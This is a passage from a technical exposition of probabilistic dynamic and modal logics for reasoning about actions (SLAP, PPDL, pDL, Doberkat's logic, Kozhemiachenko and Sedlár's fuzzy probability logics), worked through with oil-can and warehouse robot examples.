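and P(a, ⊤) is 1 or 0. At the drank state, where the robot cannot drink again, P(drink, *drank*) and P(drink, ¬*drank*) are both 0.

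To say that φ has probability at most 0.1, one usually writes that ¬φ has probability at least 0.9. If φ is an outcome of an action a, the formula ⟨a⟩≥0.9 ¬φ also implies that a is executable. A designer who wants to allow for a being impossible has to add that case separately, as in ⟨a⟩≥0.9 ¬φ ∨ ¬⟨a⟩≥1 ⊤.

Rens and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2012 logic, which also covers observations, by requiring every action's probabilities to add up to 1 in every state. Their proof rules could therefore include a step from [α]q φ to [α]1−q ¬φ. This step would be invalid in SLAP, where the total may be 0. At the drank state, for example, it would lead from the true formula [drink]0 *drank* to the false formula [drink]1 ¬*drank*.

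The definition of "possible" had to change too. In the 2012 logic, φ is a possible result of α when ¬φ does not have probability 1. By that definition, holding the can would be a possible result of grabbing it in the drank state, since P(grab, ¬*holding*) is 0 there. SLAP instead counts φ as possible when φ has a nonzero probability, which correctly rules out holding the can in that state.

The 2012 rules also include one for addition and one for subtraction, and both remain correct in SLAP. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the probability of φ or ψ is the sum of their exact probabilities. If every outcome with φ also has ψ, subtracting the exact probability of φ from that of ψ gives the probability of ψ without φ. After a grab from the floor, *holding* implies *full*, so the probability that the can is full but not held is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Lower bounds can be added in the same way, but not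 subtracted. If we know only that *full* has probability at least 0.9 and *holding* at least 0.7, we cannot conclude that the can is ever full but not held, because both could have probability 0.9.

### Probability 1 and every outcome

The formula ⟨a⟩≥1 φ differs from the box formula [a]φ wherever a is not executable. There [a]φ is true, but ⟨a⟩≥1 φ is false because the sum is 0. Even ⟨a⟩≥1 ⊤ is false there, whereas [a]⊤ is true at every state of every Kripke model. So ⟨a⟩≥1 is not a normal operator, although it satisfies the conjunction law. SLAP's notation can be confusing here because Rens and colleagues shorten [α]1 φ to [α]φ. In their sense, [drink]*drank* is false at the drank state, although the box formula that looks the same is true.

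If an action is executable, the frame is finite, and arrows lead to all the states with positive probability and no others, then φ has probability 1 after the action exactly when φ is true in every outcome. The probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes where φ is true. This sum is 1 if it includes every outcome and less than 1 if it leaves any out, since each outcome has positive probability. The same argument works for a countably infinite set of states (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), as long as the individual probabilities still add up to 1.

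When an action has a continuum of possible outcomes, a statement can have probability 1 afterwards without being true in every outcome. In Haddawy's example, an action picks a real number at random between 0 and 1. The statement "the number is not 0.5" then has probability 1, but its box formula is false because the action may pick 0.5. The same is true for every other number in the range, although the action must pick one of them. The conjunction law at probability 1 therefore holds for finitely or countably many such statements, but not for the whole set with one statement per number.

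Drawing arrows only to individual numbers with positive probability would not help, because no individual number has positive probability. The pick would then have no arrows, and [pick]⊥ would be true, where ⊥ is the formula that is false everywhere.

### Comparing one action with another

An agent choosing between two actions often needs to know only which is more likely to work, or by what factor. Suppose a two-armed robot is at least twice as likely to grab the can with its left arm as with its right. Bounds on each arm's chance of success can imply this, such as at least 0.8 for the left and at most 0.4 for the right. But the comparison also holds when the chances are 0.5 and 0.2, even though the left arm's chance is then below its bound.

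No single formula built from bounds on probabilities is true exactly when the left arm is twice as likely to succeed as the right. Suppose the numbers in a formula are all multiples of 0.1, and the left arm succeeds with probability 0.72 and the right with probability 0.36. If 0.72 drops to 0.71 and nothing else changes, the left arm is no longer twice as likely to succeed. But neither its success probability nor its failure probability has crossed a multiple of 0.1, so the formula keeps its truth value. For a formula with a finer set of numbers, we can choose the probabilities so that an even smaller change makes the comparison false without affecting the formula.

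In a closely related result reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Demey and Sack showed that no single formula built from bounds defines the condition P(p) − P(q) ≥ 0. They also showed that two models that agree on every bound agree on every such comparison. These results are compatible because all the bounds together determine each probability exactly, but a single formula contains only finitely many of them.

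Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, gave a language in which one event can be at least twice as probable as another. Its basic formulas are linear inequalities of the form

c1P(φ1) + … + cnP(φn) ≥ d,

where the coefficients c1, …, cn and the number d are rational. Multiplying by −1 gives "at most", negation gives "less than", and combining "at least" with "at most" gives equality. Fagin and colleagues used a single probability distribution, so to reason about actions we replace each P(φ) with P(a, φ). The statement about the two arms becomes

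P(left, *holding*) − 2P(right, *holding*) ≥ 0.

The left side is 0 when the chances are 0.72 and 0.36, and −0.01 after the change to 0.71.

The grammar determines whether one inequality may mention two actions. Pacuit and Sack, in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, present a version for several agents in which each inequality contains the probabilities of only one agent. A similar restriction to one action per inequality would rule out the formula about the left and right arms, but would still allow comparing two outcomes of a grab. For instance, P(grab, *holding*) − 3P(grab, *full* ∧ ¬*holding*) ≥ 0 is true on the floor, since 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

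Linear inequalities can also compare expected utilities. Suppose that holding the can is worth 10 to the robot and emptying it costs 20. A grab from the floor then has expected utility 10 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.1 = 5. Scooping succeeds with probability only 0.6, but if it never spills any oil its expected utility is 6. The formula

10P(scoop, *holding*) − 20P(scoop, ¬*full*) − 10P(grab, *holding*) + 20P(grab, ¬*full*) ≥ 0

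is therefore true, and the robot should scoop, even though a grab is more likely to get hold of the can. Separate bounds on the two actions' chances of success would point the other way.

Sums also make the earlier laws easier to state. With bounds alone, one can express additivity only for chosen numbers, as in "if the two cases have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the whole has probability 0.9". With sums, a single formula covers every number:

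P(a, φ ∧ ψ) + P(a, φ ∧ ¬ψ) = P(a, φ).

This holds even when a is not executable, since all three terms are then 0. But the usual axiom P(⊤) = 1 must become "P(a, ⊤) = 1 or P(a, ⊤) = 0".

Additivity fails if an action has several possible distributions and P stands for the largest probability that any of them gives. In the example of the dry or greasy floor, a grab succeeds with probability 0.7 or 0.4, so the largest probability of success is 0.7 and the largest probability of failure is 0.6. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* keeps the linear inequalities of Fagin and colleagues, applies them to these largest probabilities, and replaces only the additivity axiom.

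Comparisons can be written without numerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a language by Delgrande, Renne and Sack that compares two lists of formulas by the sums of their probabilities. If this language were applied to actions, saying that the left arm is twice as likely to succeed as the right would mean comparing a list that contains the left arm's success once with a list that contains the right arm's success twice.

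Expressing independence requires multiplying probabilities as well as adding them. Two outcomes φ and ψ of an action are independent when P(a, φ) × P(a, ψ) = P(a, φ ∧ ψ), and some probability logics allow such polynomial formulas. For a grab from the floor, *full* and *holding* are not independent, because the product of their probabilities is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, but the robot holds a full can with probability 0.7.

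## The probability of a sequence of actions or a plan

On the floor, the oil-can robot has no single action that gets it a drink. It has to grab the can and then drink, so its chance of success depends on both actions. Let a;b mean doing a and then b. The sequence probability P(a;b, φ) is the probability that doing so ends in a state where φ holds. To find it at a state s, take each state t that a may lead to, multiply the probability of reaching t by the probability that b leads from t to φ, and add up the products:

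P(a;b, φ) at s = the sum over all t of T(s, a, t) × (P(b, φ) at t).

For grab;drink from the floor, the sum has a term for each outcome of the grab: held, missed and knocked over. Drink is executable only after the first of these, so the other two terms are 0:

P(grab;drink, *drank*) = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.595.

The same rule covers any finite sequence. For example, the value of P(a;b;c, φ) at s is the sum over states t of T(s, a, t) times the value of P(b;c, φ) at t. The empty sequence gives φ probability 1 where φ is true and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying these probabilities relies on the Markov assumption, because the rule uses the same probabilities for b at t however the robot got there.

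Working step by step also saves computation. Ten actions with three outcomes each can unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but the rule needs only one number per state at each step. One can also calculate forwards, starting with a distribution over states and updating it for each action. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen's *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* describes a whole program this way, as an operator that turns one distribution into another. If the states form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. In *Towards a Coalgebraic Interpretation of Propositional Dynamic Logic*, Doberkat (2017) uses this general form and points out that (a;b);c and a;(b;c) have the same probabilities.

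### When a plan gets stuck

P(grab;drink, ¬*drank*) is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. Adding this to 0.595 gives a total of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the grab fails and the robot then cannot drink. In this frame, each individual action has a total probability of 0 or 1, but a sequence can have any total in between. A low probability of ¬*drank* after grab;drink is therefore no evidence that the plan works, since the robot may never reach the drinking step.

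Dividing by the total gives 0.595 / 0.7 = 0.85, the probability that the robot drinks the oil *given* that drink turned out to be executable. A robot deciding whether to start the plan needs 0.595, which counts getting stuck as a failure. An engineer who wants to know which step is weak needs 0.85, because it leaves out earlier failures. The success rate in records that include only completed attempts is also an estimate of 0.85.

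The conditional probability is a poor basis for choosing between plans. If the two robots drink equally well, the one with the new gripper has a 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8415 chance of getting the oil and the one with the worn gripper has a 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 chance, yet the conditional probability is 0.85 for both.

Non-probabilistic dynamic logic makes a similar distinction. In *Dynamic Logic*, Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn read [α]φ as "if α halts, it halts in a state where φ is true". In a finite frame, if α has some chance of being completed, the conditional probability of φ is 1 exactly when [α]φ is true. For the unconditional probability to be 1, α must also be certain not to get stuck. From here on, P(a;b, φ) is the unconditional probability.

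### Nested bounds

The formula ⟨a⟩≥q ⟨b⟩≥r φ also concerns two actions in a row. It is true if a has probability at least q of leading to a state where b has probability at least r of producing φ. Multiplying these two bounds gives an indirect lower bound of q × r on P(a;b, φ), though the true value is often higher.

Suppose that a leads with probability 0.5 to a state u, where b is sure to produce φ, and with probability 0.5 to a state v, where b produces φ with probability 0.2. Then P(a;b, φ) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both of these formulas are true:

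- ⟨a⟩≥0.5 ⟨b⟩≥1 φ, which guarantees only 0.5 because it ignores the successes from v;
- ⟨a⟩≥1 ⟨b⟩≥0.2 φ, which guarantees only 0.2 because it treats u as if it were no better than v.

The whole family of nested bounds does determine the sequence probability. For each r, let g(r) be the largest q for which ⟨a⟩≥q ⟨b⟩≥r φ is true. Here g(r) is 1 for every r up to 0.2, since both u and v meet the bound, and 0.5 for every r from there up to 1, since only u does. The area under the graph of g is

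0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

This works because a state counts towards g(r) exactly when its own chance of success is at least r. So v adds 0.5 to g(r) over an interval of length 0.2, and u adds 0.5 over an interval of length 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 1, the two products in the definition of P(a;b, φ).

Two nested bounds were enough in this frame, but no single formula built from nested bounds is true exactly when P(a;b, φ) is at least 0.6. As with comparisons between two actions, this is because in some frames a tiny change in the probabilities brings P(a;b, φ) below 0.6 without any of them crossing one of the finitely many numbers in the formula. The linear inequalities of Fagin and colleagues don't help if they contain only single actions, because computing P(a;b, φ) requires multiplying probabilities from different states.

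Nested bounds can also distinguish situations that have the same sequence probability. If a always led to one state where b produced φ with probability 0.6, P(a;b, φ) would still be 0.6, but ⟨a⟩≥0.5 ⟨b⟩≥1 φ would be false. The difference matters to an agent that can observe the state after a and choose an action other than b.

A language for specifying whole plans therefore needs its own formula ⟨a;b⟩≥q φ, which is true where P(a;b, φ) is at least q. *Probabilistic Temporal Logics via the Modal Mu-Calculus*, by Narasimha, Cleaveland and Iyer, extends this idea with a logic in which a formula can specify a set of observations of a system and the logic measures the probability of the whole set.

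### Tests, branches and retries

A sensible robot would not try to drink without the can, and after a harmless miss it would try again. To write such plans, dynamic logic adds three constructions to sequences. A test A? does nothing if A is true and otherwise blocks, or in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "if A then skip else abort". The program α∪β means doing either α or β, with nothing to settle which. The program α* means doing α any finite number of times, including none. Harel and colleagues use these to define the usual branches and loops:

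- "if A then α else β" is (A?;α) ∪ (¬A?;β);
- "while A do α" is (A?;α)*;¬A?.

Tests are easy to add to a probabilistic frame. P(A?, φ) is 1 where A and φ are both true, and 0 elsewhere. In a branch, exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so there is no choice between programs, and the branch has the same probability of φ as the program whose test succeeds.

One plan is for the robot to grab the can, grab again if *full* ∧ ¬*holding* is then true, and finally drink if *holding* is true. It gets hold of the can on the first attempt with probability 0.7, and on the second with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. So it ends up holding the can with probability 0.84, and drinks the oil with probability 0.84 × 0.85 = 0.714.

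The condition for retrying has to include *full*. If the robot tried again whenever it was not holding the can, it would also try after knocking the can over, when grab is not executable. Its chance of drinking would still be 0.714, but with probability 0.1 it would get stuck halfway through the plan.

If the robot keeps trying for as long as the can is full and on the floor, it gets hold of the can at the nth attempt if it misses n − 1 times and then succeeds. Adding up these cases gives a geometric series:

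0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.7 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875.

The chance of drinking is then 0.875 × 0.85 = 0.74375. The table shows where each plan can end.

| Plan | Drank | Spilled | Knocked over | Still on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab once, drink if held | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Retry once if missed | 0.714 | 0.126 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Retry without limit | 0.74375 | 0.13125 | 0.125 | 0 |

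The first retry raises the chance of drinking by 0.119, while all later retries together add less than 0.03. Retrying cannot help once the can is empty, and each new attempt may knock the can over.

An endless run of misses is possible, in the sense that the arrows allow it, but its probability is 0 because the probability of n misses in a row, 0.2ⁿ, approaches 0 as n grows. The loop therefore ends with probability 1, which computer scientists call almost-sure termination.

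A shorter way to find 0.875 is to let h be the robot's chance of eventually holding the can. After a miss the robot is back where it started, so h = 0.7 + 0.2h, which gives h = 0.875. Some equations of this kind have more than one solution. For a robot that always missed, the equation would be h = h, which every probability satisfies, and the right answer is the smallest solution, 0. For this reason Morgan and McIver (1999), in *An expectation-transformer model for probabilistic temporal logic*, define "eventually" as the least solution of such an equation. Programs that check agents against probabilistic specifications solve large systems of these equations.

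### Kozen's PPDL: formulas as functions

Nested bounds lose information because each one replaces a probability with true or false before the next one uses it. Dexter Kozen's logic PPDL, from *A probabilistic PDL* (1985), avoids this by using formulas that stand for functions from states to real numbers. An ordinary proposition becomes the function with value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. A program α and a function f give a new function, E(α, f), whose value at a state is the expected value of f after running α from that state. When f stands for a proposition φ, E(α, f) is P(α, φ).

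For sequences, the rule is E(a;b, f) = E(a, E(b, f)), which nests the two steps with no threshold between them. Let f be the function for *drank*. Then E(drink, f) is 0.85 at the held state and 0 everywhere else. Applying grab to that function gives 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 at the floor state.

The functions can also represent gains and losses. Suppose that drinking the oil is worth 10, wasting it −20, and leaving it in the can 0. For the plan "grab once, drink if held", the value at the held state just before drinking is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5. The value on the floor before the grab is 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.85. Morgan and McIver also mention using such functions to find the expected number of steps before a program ends. With unlimited retries, the robot makes 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1.25 grabs on average.

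The drawback is that a formula no longer has to be either true or false, so "and" and "not" need new definitions. Taking the smaller of two values for "and" fails for the same reason that lower bounds broke the conjunction law. Morgan and McIver instead use the sum of the two values minus 1, or 0 if that is negative, which is the bound in that law. PPDL also has no open choices, since chance settles everything that the program's tests do not. However, it has a procedure that decides in polynomial space whether formulas about well-structured programs are valid.

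Feldman and Harel's logic, Pr(DL), also leaves out open choice. PPDL is propositional, but Pr(DL) is first-order, so Pr(DL) can describe programs that calculate with numbers and make random choices. For example, a specification could concern the value of a counter after a loop. However, proofs in Pr(DL) rely on the truths of a theory of analysis, which no machine can list in full.

### Doberkat's rules for open choice

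In ordinary dynamic logic, the relation for α∪β is the union of the relations for α and β. Doberkat points out that two probability distributions have no such union. The same problem arises for α*. To solve it, he first uses rewriting rules to turn a program into a choice, possibly infinite, between sequences of basic actions. For example, a;(b∪c) becomes a;b ∪ a;c. He then uses the product rule to give the sequences their probabilities, and a separate rule to combine the alternatives.

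Doberkat's formulas contain upper bounds of the form "φ has probability less than q after π". One of his rules checks such a bound for π₁∪π₂ by dividing q into two parts. The probability of φ must be below one part after π₁ and below the other after π₂. In effect, the two probabilities must add up to less than q.

This rule gives an odd result when both alternatives are the same. The probability that a grab knocks the can over is 0.1, so grab satisfies the bound "less than 0.15". But grab∪grab fails it, because 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Doberkat requires a choice between a program and itself to be equivalent to the program alone. He states that his rule meets this requirement, but the example shows that it does not. A simple repair is to require φ to have probability less than q after each alternative separately. His general definition of a model allows this because it leaves the choice of rule open.

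For α*, the corresponding rule adds the probabilities after zero runs of α, one run, two runs and so on. This sometimes gives a sensible answer. The probability that the can has been knocked over after exactly n grabs is 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 1, and these probabilities sum to 0.125, as in the table. Adding them works because the robot can knock the can over only once. But for "the can is full and on the floor", the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1.25, which satisfies no bound up to 1.

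The rewriting stage has a drawback too, because it removes the difference between choosing before and after a random event. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, and φ is "the call matches the coin". If an opponent has to fix the call before the flip, φ has probability 0.5 whichever call it makes. If the opponent can look at the coin first, it can always make the wrong call, and φ has probability 0. The program (flip;heads) ∪ (flip;tails) naturally describes the first case, and flip;(heads∪tails) the second. Doberkat's rewriting rule treats them as the same program. This is harmless for relations, which record only what is possible, but it changes the answer once the outcomes have probabilities.

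In exchange, Doberkat's logic provides an interpretation of sequence, choice and repetition over very general state spaces, including continua. The rule for α* then needs extra conditions on the measurable sets, because there are uncountably many ways to divide q into an infinite series of parts. The 2017 logic also leaves out tests, so it cannot express "drink if held". An earlier paper by Doberkat includes them, after adding enough measurable sets to the models. *A Stochastic Interpretation of Game Logic* (Doberkat, 2014) studies a logic of two-person games that contains propositional dynamic logic.

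### pDL: a guarantee against every choice

The logic pDL treats an open choice as if an adversary made it. *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (Pardo, Johnsen and colleagues, 2022) presents it for a programming language that has both random and open choices. The open choice between programs s₁ and s₂ is written s₁ ⊓ s₂. The formula [s]p φ is true in a state if φ has probability at least p after s, however the open choices turn out. This is a lower bound like ⟨a⟩≥q φ, not a box, despite the square brackets. Formally, each policy settles all the open choices, and p must be no greater than the infimum of the resulting probabilities (their minimum, if there is one). An agent that made the choices itself would look for the largest probability instead.

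For an open choice, [s₁ ⊓ s₂]p φ is true exactly when [s₁]p φ and [s₂]p φ are both true. For a random choice that picks s₁ with probability e, the bounds p₁ and p₂ for the two programs combine into e × p₁ + (1 − e) × p₂.

In the example of the dry or greasy floor, a grab succeeds with probability 0.7 or 0.4. If the robot grabs once and drinks if it holds the can, pDL can guarantee *drank* only with probability 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. It can also guarantee ¬*drank* with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 1 − 0.595 = 0.405. Pardo and colleagues prove that two such guarantees enclose the true probability under any policy, so the robot's chance of drinking is between 0.34 and 0.595. This theorem partly makes up for pDL's lack of a separate operator for upper bounds. Negating [s]p φ does not give an upper bound, since ¬[s]p φ means only that *some* policy brings the probability below p.

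The bound p in pDL can vary from state to state, which solves the problem with nested bounds. In the example with u and v, pDL can express that b produces φ with probability at least p, where p is 1 at u and 0.2 at v. The rule for sequences then takes the expected value of p after a, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Pardo and colleagues apply the logic to the Monty Hall game. A host hides a prize behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks a door at random. The host then opens another door, which has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. The host's decisions are open choices. Switching loses only if the contestant's first pick was right, so it wins with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 wherever the prize is, and the minimum over the three hiding places is also 2/3. Pardo and colleagues describe this as a chance of "at most 2/3", but their formula is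 a lower bound, so they have derived *at least* 2/3. Showing that switching is better also requires an upper bound for staying. A contestant who stays has the wrong door with probability at least 2/3, and so wins with probability at most 1/3.

The logic applies only to programs that end with probability 1 under every policy and never get stuck. Pardo and colleagues note that this restriction means they don't have to divide by the probability of finishing. It also rules out grab;drink on its own, so the robot needs the test "if held" before it drinks.

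The only loop rule that Pardo and colleagues give replaces a loop with one run of its body followed by the same loop. This is enough when the number of runs is fixed, as in their program that estimates a probability from n random trials. With a true value of 0.5 and 20 trials, the estimate is off by more than 0.2 less than 5% of the time. For the robot that retries without limit, unrolling the loop n times and assuming nothing about the rest shows that it gets hold of the can with probability at least 0.875 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). This bound is 0.7 for n = 1, 0.84 for n = 2 and 0.868 for n = 3, and it approaches 0.875 without reaching it. Pardo and colleagues leave stronger loop rules to later work. In *Towards a Proof System for Probabilistic Dynamic Logic* (2024), Johnsen, Kamburjan and colleagues have since begun to automate reasoning in pDL. Their prototype runs a program forwards with symbols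 in place of particular values, collects the constraints on its probabilities, and passes them to an automatic solver.

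## Formulas whose truth value is a probability

The claim that a gripper succeeds with probability at least 0.7 is false if the probability is 0.69, and just as false if the gripper never succeeds. One way to keep this difference is to use a fuzzy logic, in which every formula has a truth degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Such degrees suit vague statements such as "it is cold outside". Hájek, Godo and Esteva (1995) applied this idea to probability in *Fuzzy logic and probability*. (This is the logician Petr Hájek, not the Hájek who defends probabilities for one's own acts.) For an ordinary statement α, which is true or false at each state, they add a vague statement Pr(α), meaning "α is probable". The truth degree of Pr(α) is the probability of α, so if the robot is holding the can with probability 0.7, Pr(*holding*) is true to degree 0.7.

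Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár combined such formulas with actions in their 2025 paper. Writing v(φ) for the truth degree of φ at the current state, the main clauses of their logic are:

| Formula | Truth degree |
|---|---|
| Pr(α) | the probability of α |
| ¬φ | 1 − v(φ) |
| φ → χ | 1 if v(φ) ≤ v(χ), otherwise 1 − (v(φ) − v(χ)) |
| φ ↔ χ | 1 minus the difference between v(φ) and v(χ) |
| φ • χ | v(φ) × v(χ) |
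| φ →Π χ | 1 if v(φ) ≤ v(χ), otherwise v(χ) / v(φ) |
| △φ | 1 if v(φ) = 1, otherwise 0 |
| [a]φ | the infimum of v(φ) over the states that a can lead to |
| ⟨a⟩φ | the supremum of v(φ) over the same states |

With finitely many outcomes, the infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest values. Every rational number from 0 to 1 can also be used as a formula, and its truth degree is the number itself.

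The arrow → is Łukasiewicz implication. The degree of φ → χ is 1 minus the amount by which the degree of φ exceeds that of χ, or 1 if it doesn't exceed it, so the formula means that φ is not much higher than χ. For example, 0.7 → Pr(*holding*) means that the probability of holding the can is not much less than 0.7. Its degree is 1 − (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.9 if that probability is 0.6, 0.4 if it is 0.1, and 1 if it is 0.7 or more. Putting △ in front gives back the ordinary bound, so △(0.7 → Pr(*holding*)) has degree 0 when the probability is 0.6 and degree 1 when it is 0.7. In a similar example in their 2026 paper, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár describe the degree as the shortfall itself, which would be 0.1 here, but their definition gives 0.9.

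The 0.9 is not the probability of anything. It measures how close one probability comes to a target.

The product and the second arrow, →Π, express multiplication and division. The formula Pr(β) →Π Pr(α ∧ β) gives the conditional probability of α given β. After a grab from the floor, the probability that the robot is holding the can, given that the can is full, is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If β has probability 0, the formula has degree 1 by convention, which can be misleading. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár measure independence with Pr(α ∧ β) ↔ (Pr(α) • Pr(β)), whose degree is high whenever the two sides are close. *Full* and *holding* are not independent after a grab, but the formula still has degree 1 − (0.7 − 0.63) = 0.93.

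### The warehouse robot

In the 2025 paper's frames, each state has its own probability measure. The warehouse robot finds the right item with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Let *right* mean that the robot has returned with the right item. Flipping the switch before the robot sets out leads from the lit starting state to the dark one, and vice versa. So [flip]Pr(*right*) has degree 0.2 in the lit state and 0.8 in the dark state.

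The formula Pr(*right*) → [flip]Pr(*right*) means that flipping the switch cannot lower the chance of success by much. Its degree is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 in the lit state and 1 in the dark state, where flipping the switch raises the chance of success. If → is replaced with ↔, the formula means that the flip does not change the chance much in either direction. Its degree is then 0.4 in both states.

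An implication can compare two such formulas. Suppose someone can also wait, which changes nothing. In the lit state, "waiting cannot lower the chance much" has degree 1 and "flipping cannot lower the chance much" has degree 0.4. The implication from the first to the second has degree 0.4, so the claim that waiting is not much safer than flipping is more false than true.

For the oil-can robot, whose frame needs the extra state "grab under way", ⟨grab⟩Pr(*holding*) has degree 0.7 on the floor. The diamond is a better choice here than the box because, like P(grab, *holding*), it gives 0 where the robot cannot grab. The box would give 1 there, since the infimum over no outcomes is 1.

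Products can follow a path through several states. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár turn a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state, into one of their frames by adding a label for moving to each state. They then multiply the probabilities along a path. With a *held* arrow from "grab under way" to the held state, and a "drink under way" state after that, the same method gives

⟨grab⟩(Pr(*holding*) • ⟨held⟩⟨drink⟩Pr(*drank*)),

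which has degree 0.595 on the floor, the same value as P(grab;drink, *drank*).

### Lower and upper probabilities

If the floor may be dry or greasy, and a grab succeeds with probability 0.7 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a greasy one, two grab arrows in the 2025 frames lead to two "under way" states with different measures. Then [grab]Pr(*holding*) has degree 0.4 and ⟨grab⟩Pr(*holding*) has degree 0.7. These are the lower and upper probabilities of holding the can, meaning the smallest and largest probabilities across the two cases. The box and diamond already express them, so the logic needs no special operators.

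The same formulas can also describe ignorance. Let □ and ◇ be the box and diamond for a person who cannot see whether the warehouse light is on. Then □Pr(*right*) has degree 0.2 and ◇Pr(*right*) has degree 0.8, so □Pr(*right*) ↔ ◇Pr(*right*) has degree 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. This degree measures how close the person's information comes to determining the probability, and would be 1 if the lower and upper values were equal. In 2025 Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár correctly described it as a measure of certainty. In 2026 they treated it as a measure of *uncertainty*, and wrote "the uncertainty is not much higher than 0.2" as 0.2 → (□Pr(p) ↔ ◇Pr(p)). The constant should be 0.8, because a gap of at most 0.2 means a certainty of at least 0.8.

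In this logic, each action at each state has its own set of probability distributions, whereas the earlier logic of upper probabilities has one fixed set for the whole model. The lower probability of success can therefore be 0.4 after a grab and a different value after a scoop, and one formula can compare the two.

### Actions and knowledge inside Pr

The 2025 logic allows no modalities inside Pr, while the 2026 logic allows action and knowledge modalities both inside and outside it. Every agent has its own probability measure at every state, so Pr_A(α) is the probability that agent A gives to α. The formula K_A α means that A knows α, i.e. α holds in every state that A cannot distinguish from the actual one. An extra "agent" stands for objective probability.

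The formulas Pr([a]p) and [a]Pr(p) look similar but can have very different values. Suppose a grab from a dry floor always succeeds, while a grab from a greasy floor may succeed or miss. The model has four states and covers only one grab:

| State | Where a grab can lead | Probability measure at the state |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | held | dry 0.6, greasy 0.4 |
| Greasy floor | held or missed | dry 0.6, greasy 0.4 |
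| Held | – | held 1 |
| Missed | – | missed 1 |

Inside Pr, the formula [grab]*holding* is either true or false. It is true on the dry floor and false on the greasy floor, so Pr([grab]*holding*) has degree 0.6 on both floors, the probability that a grab is sure to succeed. By contrast, [grab]Pr(*holding*) is the lowest probability of *holding* after the grab. This is 1 on the dry floor, because the only outcome is the held state, where *holding* has probability 1. It is 0 on the greasy floor, because the robot may miss.

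Neither formula gives the overall chance of success. If a grab from the greasy floor worked half the time, that chance would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the arrows in this model have no such numbers. This matters for some of Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's own examples. In an auction between A and B, they read Pr_A([bid](B folds)) as A's probability that B will fold after an aggressive bid. The reading is right if the bid has exactly one outcome in each state. Otherwise, the formula leaves out every state where B might fold but might not. They also express "p is twice as likely to hold after a as to fail" by

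△((½ • Pr([a]p)) ↔ Pr([a]¬p)).

If an agent is certain the floor is greasy, Pr([grab]*holding*) and Pr([grab]¬*holding*) are both 0, so the formula is completely true no matter how often grabs from a greasy floor succeed.

One remedy is to let the starting state determine how the noise turns out, with separate states for a clean catch, a miss and a knock. A grab then has one outcome in each state, and if the states have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Pr([grab]*holding*) is 0.7, as it should be. Impossible actions need a separate fix, because [drink]*drank* is true in any state that no drink arrow leaves. If the can on the floor is such a state, a robot certain that the can is there gives [drink]*drank* probability 1. Requiring that the robot can drink, as in Pr([drink]*drank* ∧ ⟨drink⟩⊤), lowers the probability to 0.

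When the language includes knowledge, the order of the modalities also matters. Pr([a]K_A p) is the probability that A is sure to know p after a, whereas Pr(K_A[a]p) is the probability that A already knows that a will bring about p. A robot about to open a box may be sure to learn what is inside without knowing it yet. Placing knowledge outside Pr again gives lower probabilities. In the auction, A makes a bid r that reveals something about its hand, but does not know how B will interpret it. The value of [r]K_A Pr_B(*strong*) is the lowest probability that B might assign to A's having a strong hand, across all outcomes of the bid and all possibilities consistent with A's information.

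### How hard the reasoning is

Computing a formula's degree in a given finite model of the 2025 logic takes polynomial time. Deciding whether premises entail a conclusion is harder. Entailment here means that the conclusion has degree 1 wherever all the premises do. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete over finitely branching frames, where each action has finitely many outcomes in each state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input's length. In the 2026 logic, deciding whether a formula can have degree 1 is also PSPACE-complete over finitely branching frames, so allowing modalities inside Pr does not move the problem to a harder class.

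Their procedure searches for a counterexample. It breaks formulas into constraints on the degrees of their parts, and creates a new state whenever a constraint requires an action to have a suitable outcome. At each state it also checks that the required probabilities are compatible. For example, Pr(p) = 0.7, Pr(q) = 0.6 and Pr(p ∧ q) = 0.2 cannot all hold, because p ∨ q would then have probability 1.1. In the 2025 logic, n propositions allow 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, which would be too many to store. But if only r different formulas of the form Pr(α) occur, a measure that gives positive probability to at most r + 1 combinations is enough. The procedure deletes each state after checking it, so it uses little memory. The decision problem is still PSPACE-hard, because ordinary modal logic without probabilities already is.

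The restriction to finitely branching frames excludes some real possibilities. Suppose an action called *tune* can leave the gripper at any of infinitely many settings, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and setting i gives *success* the probability i/(i + 1). The probabilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Consider

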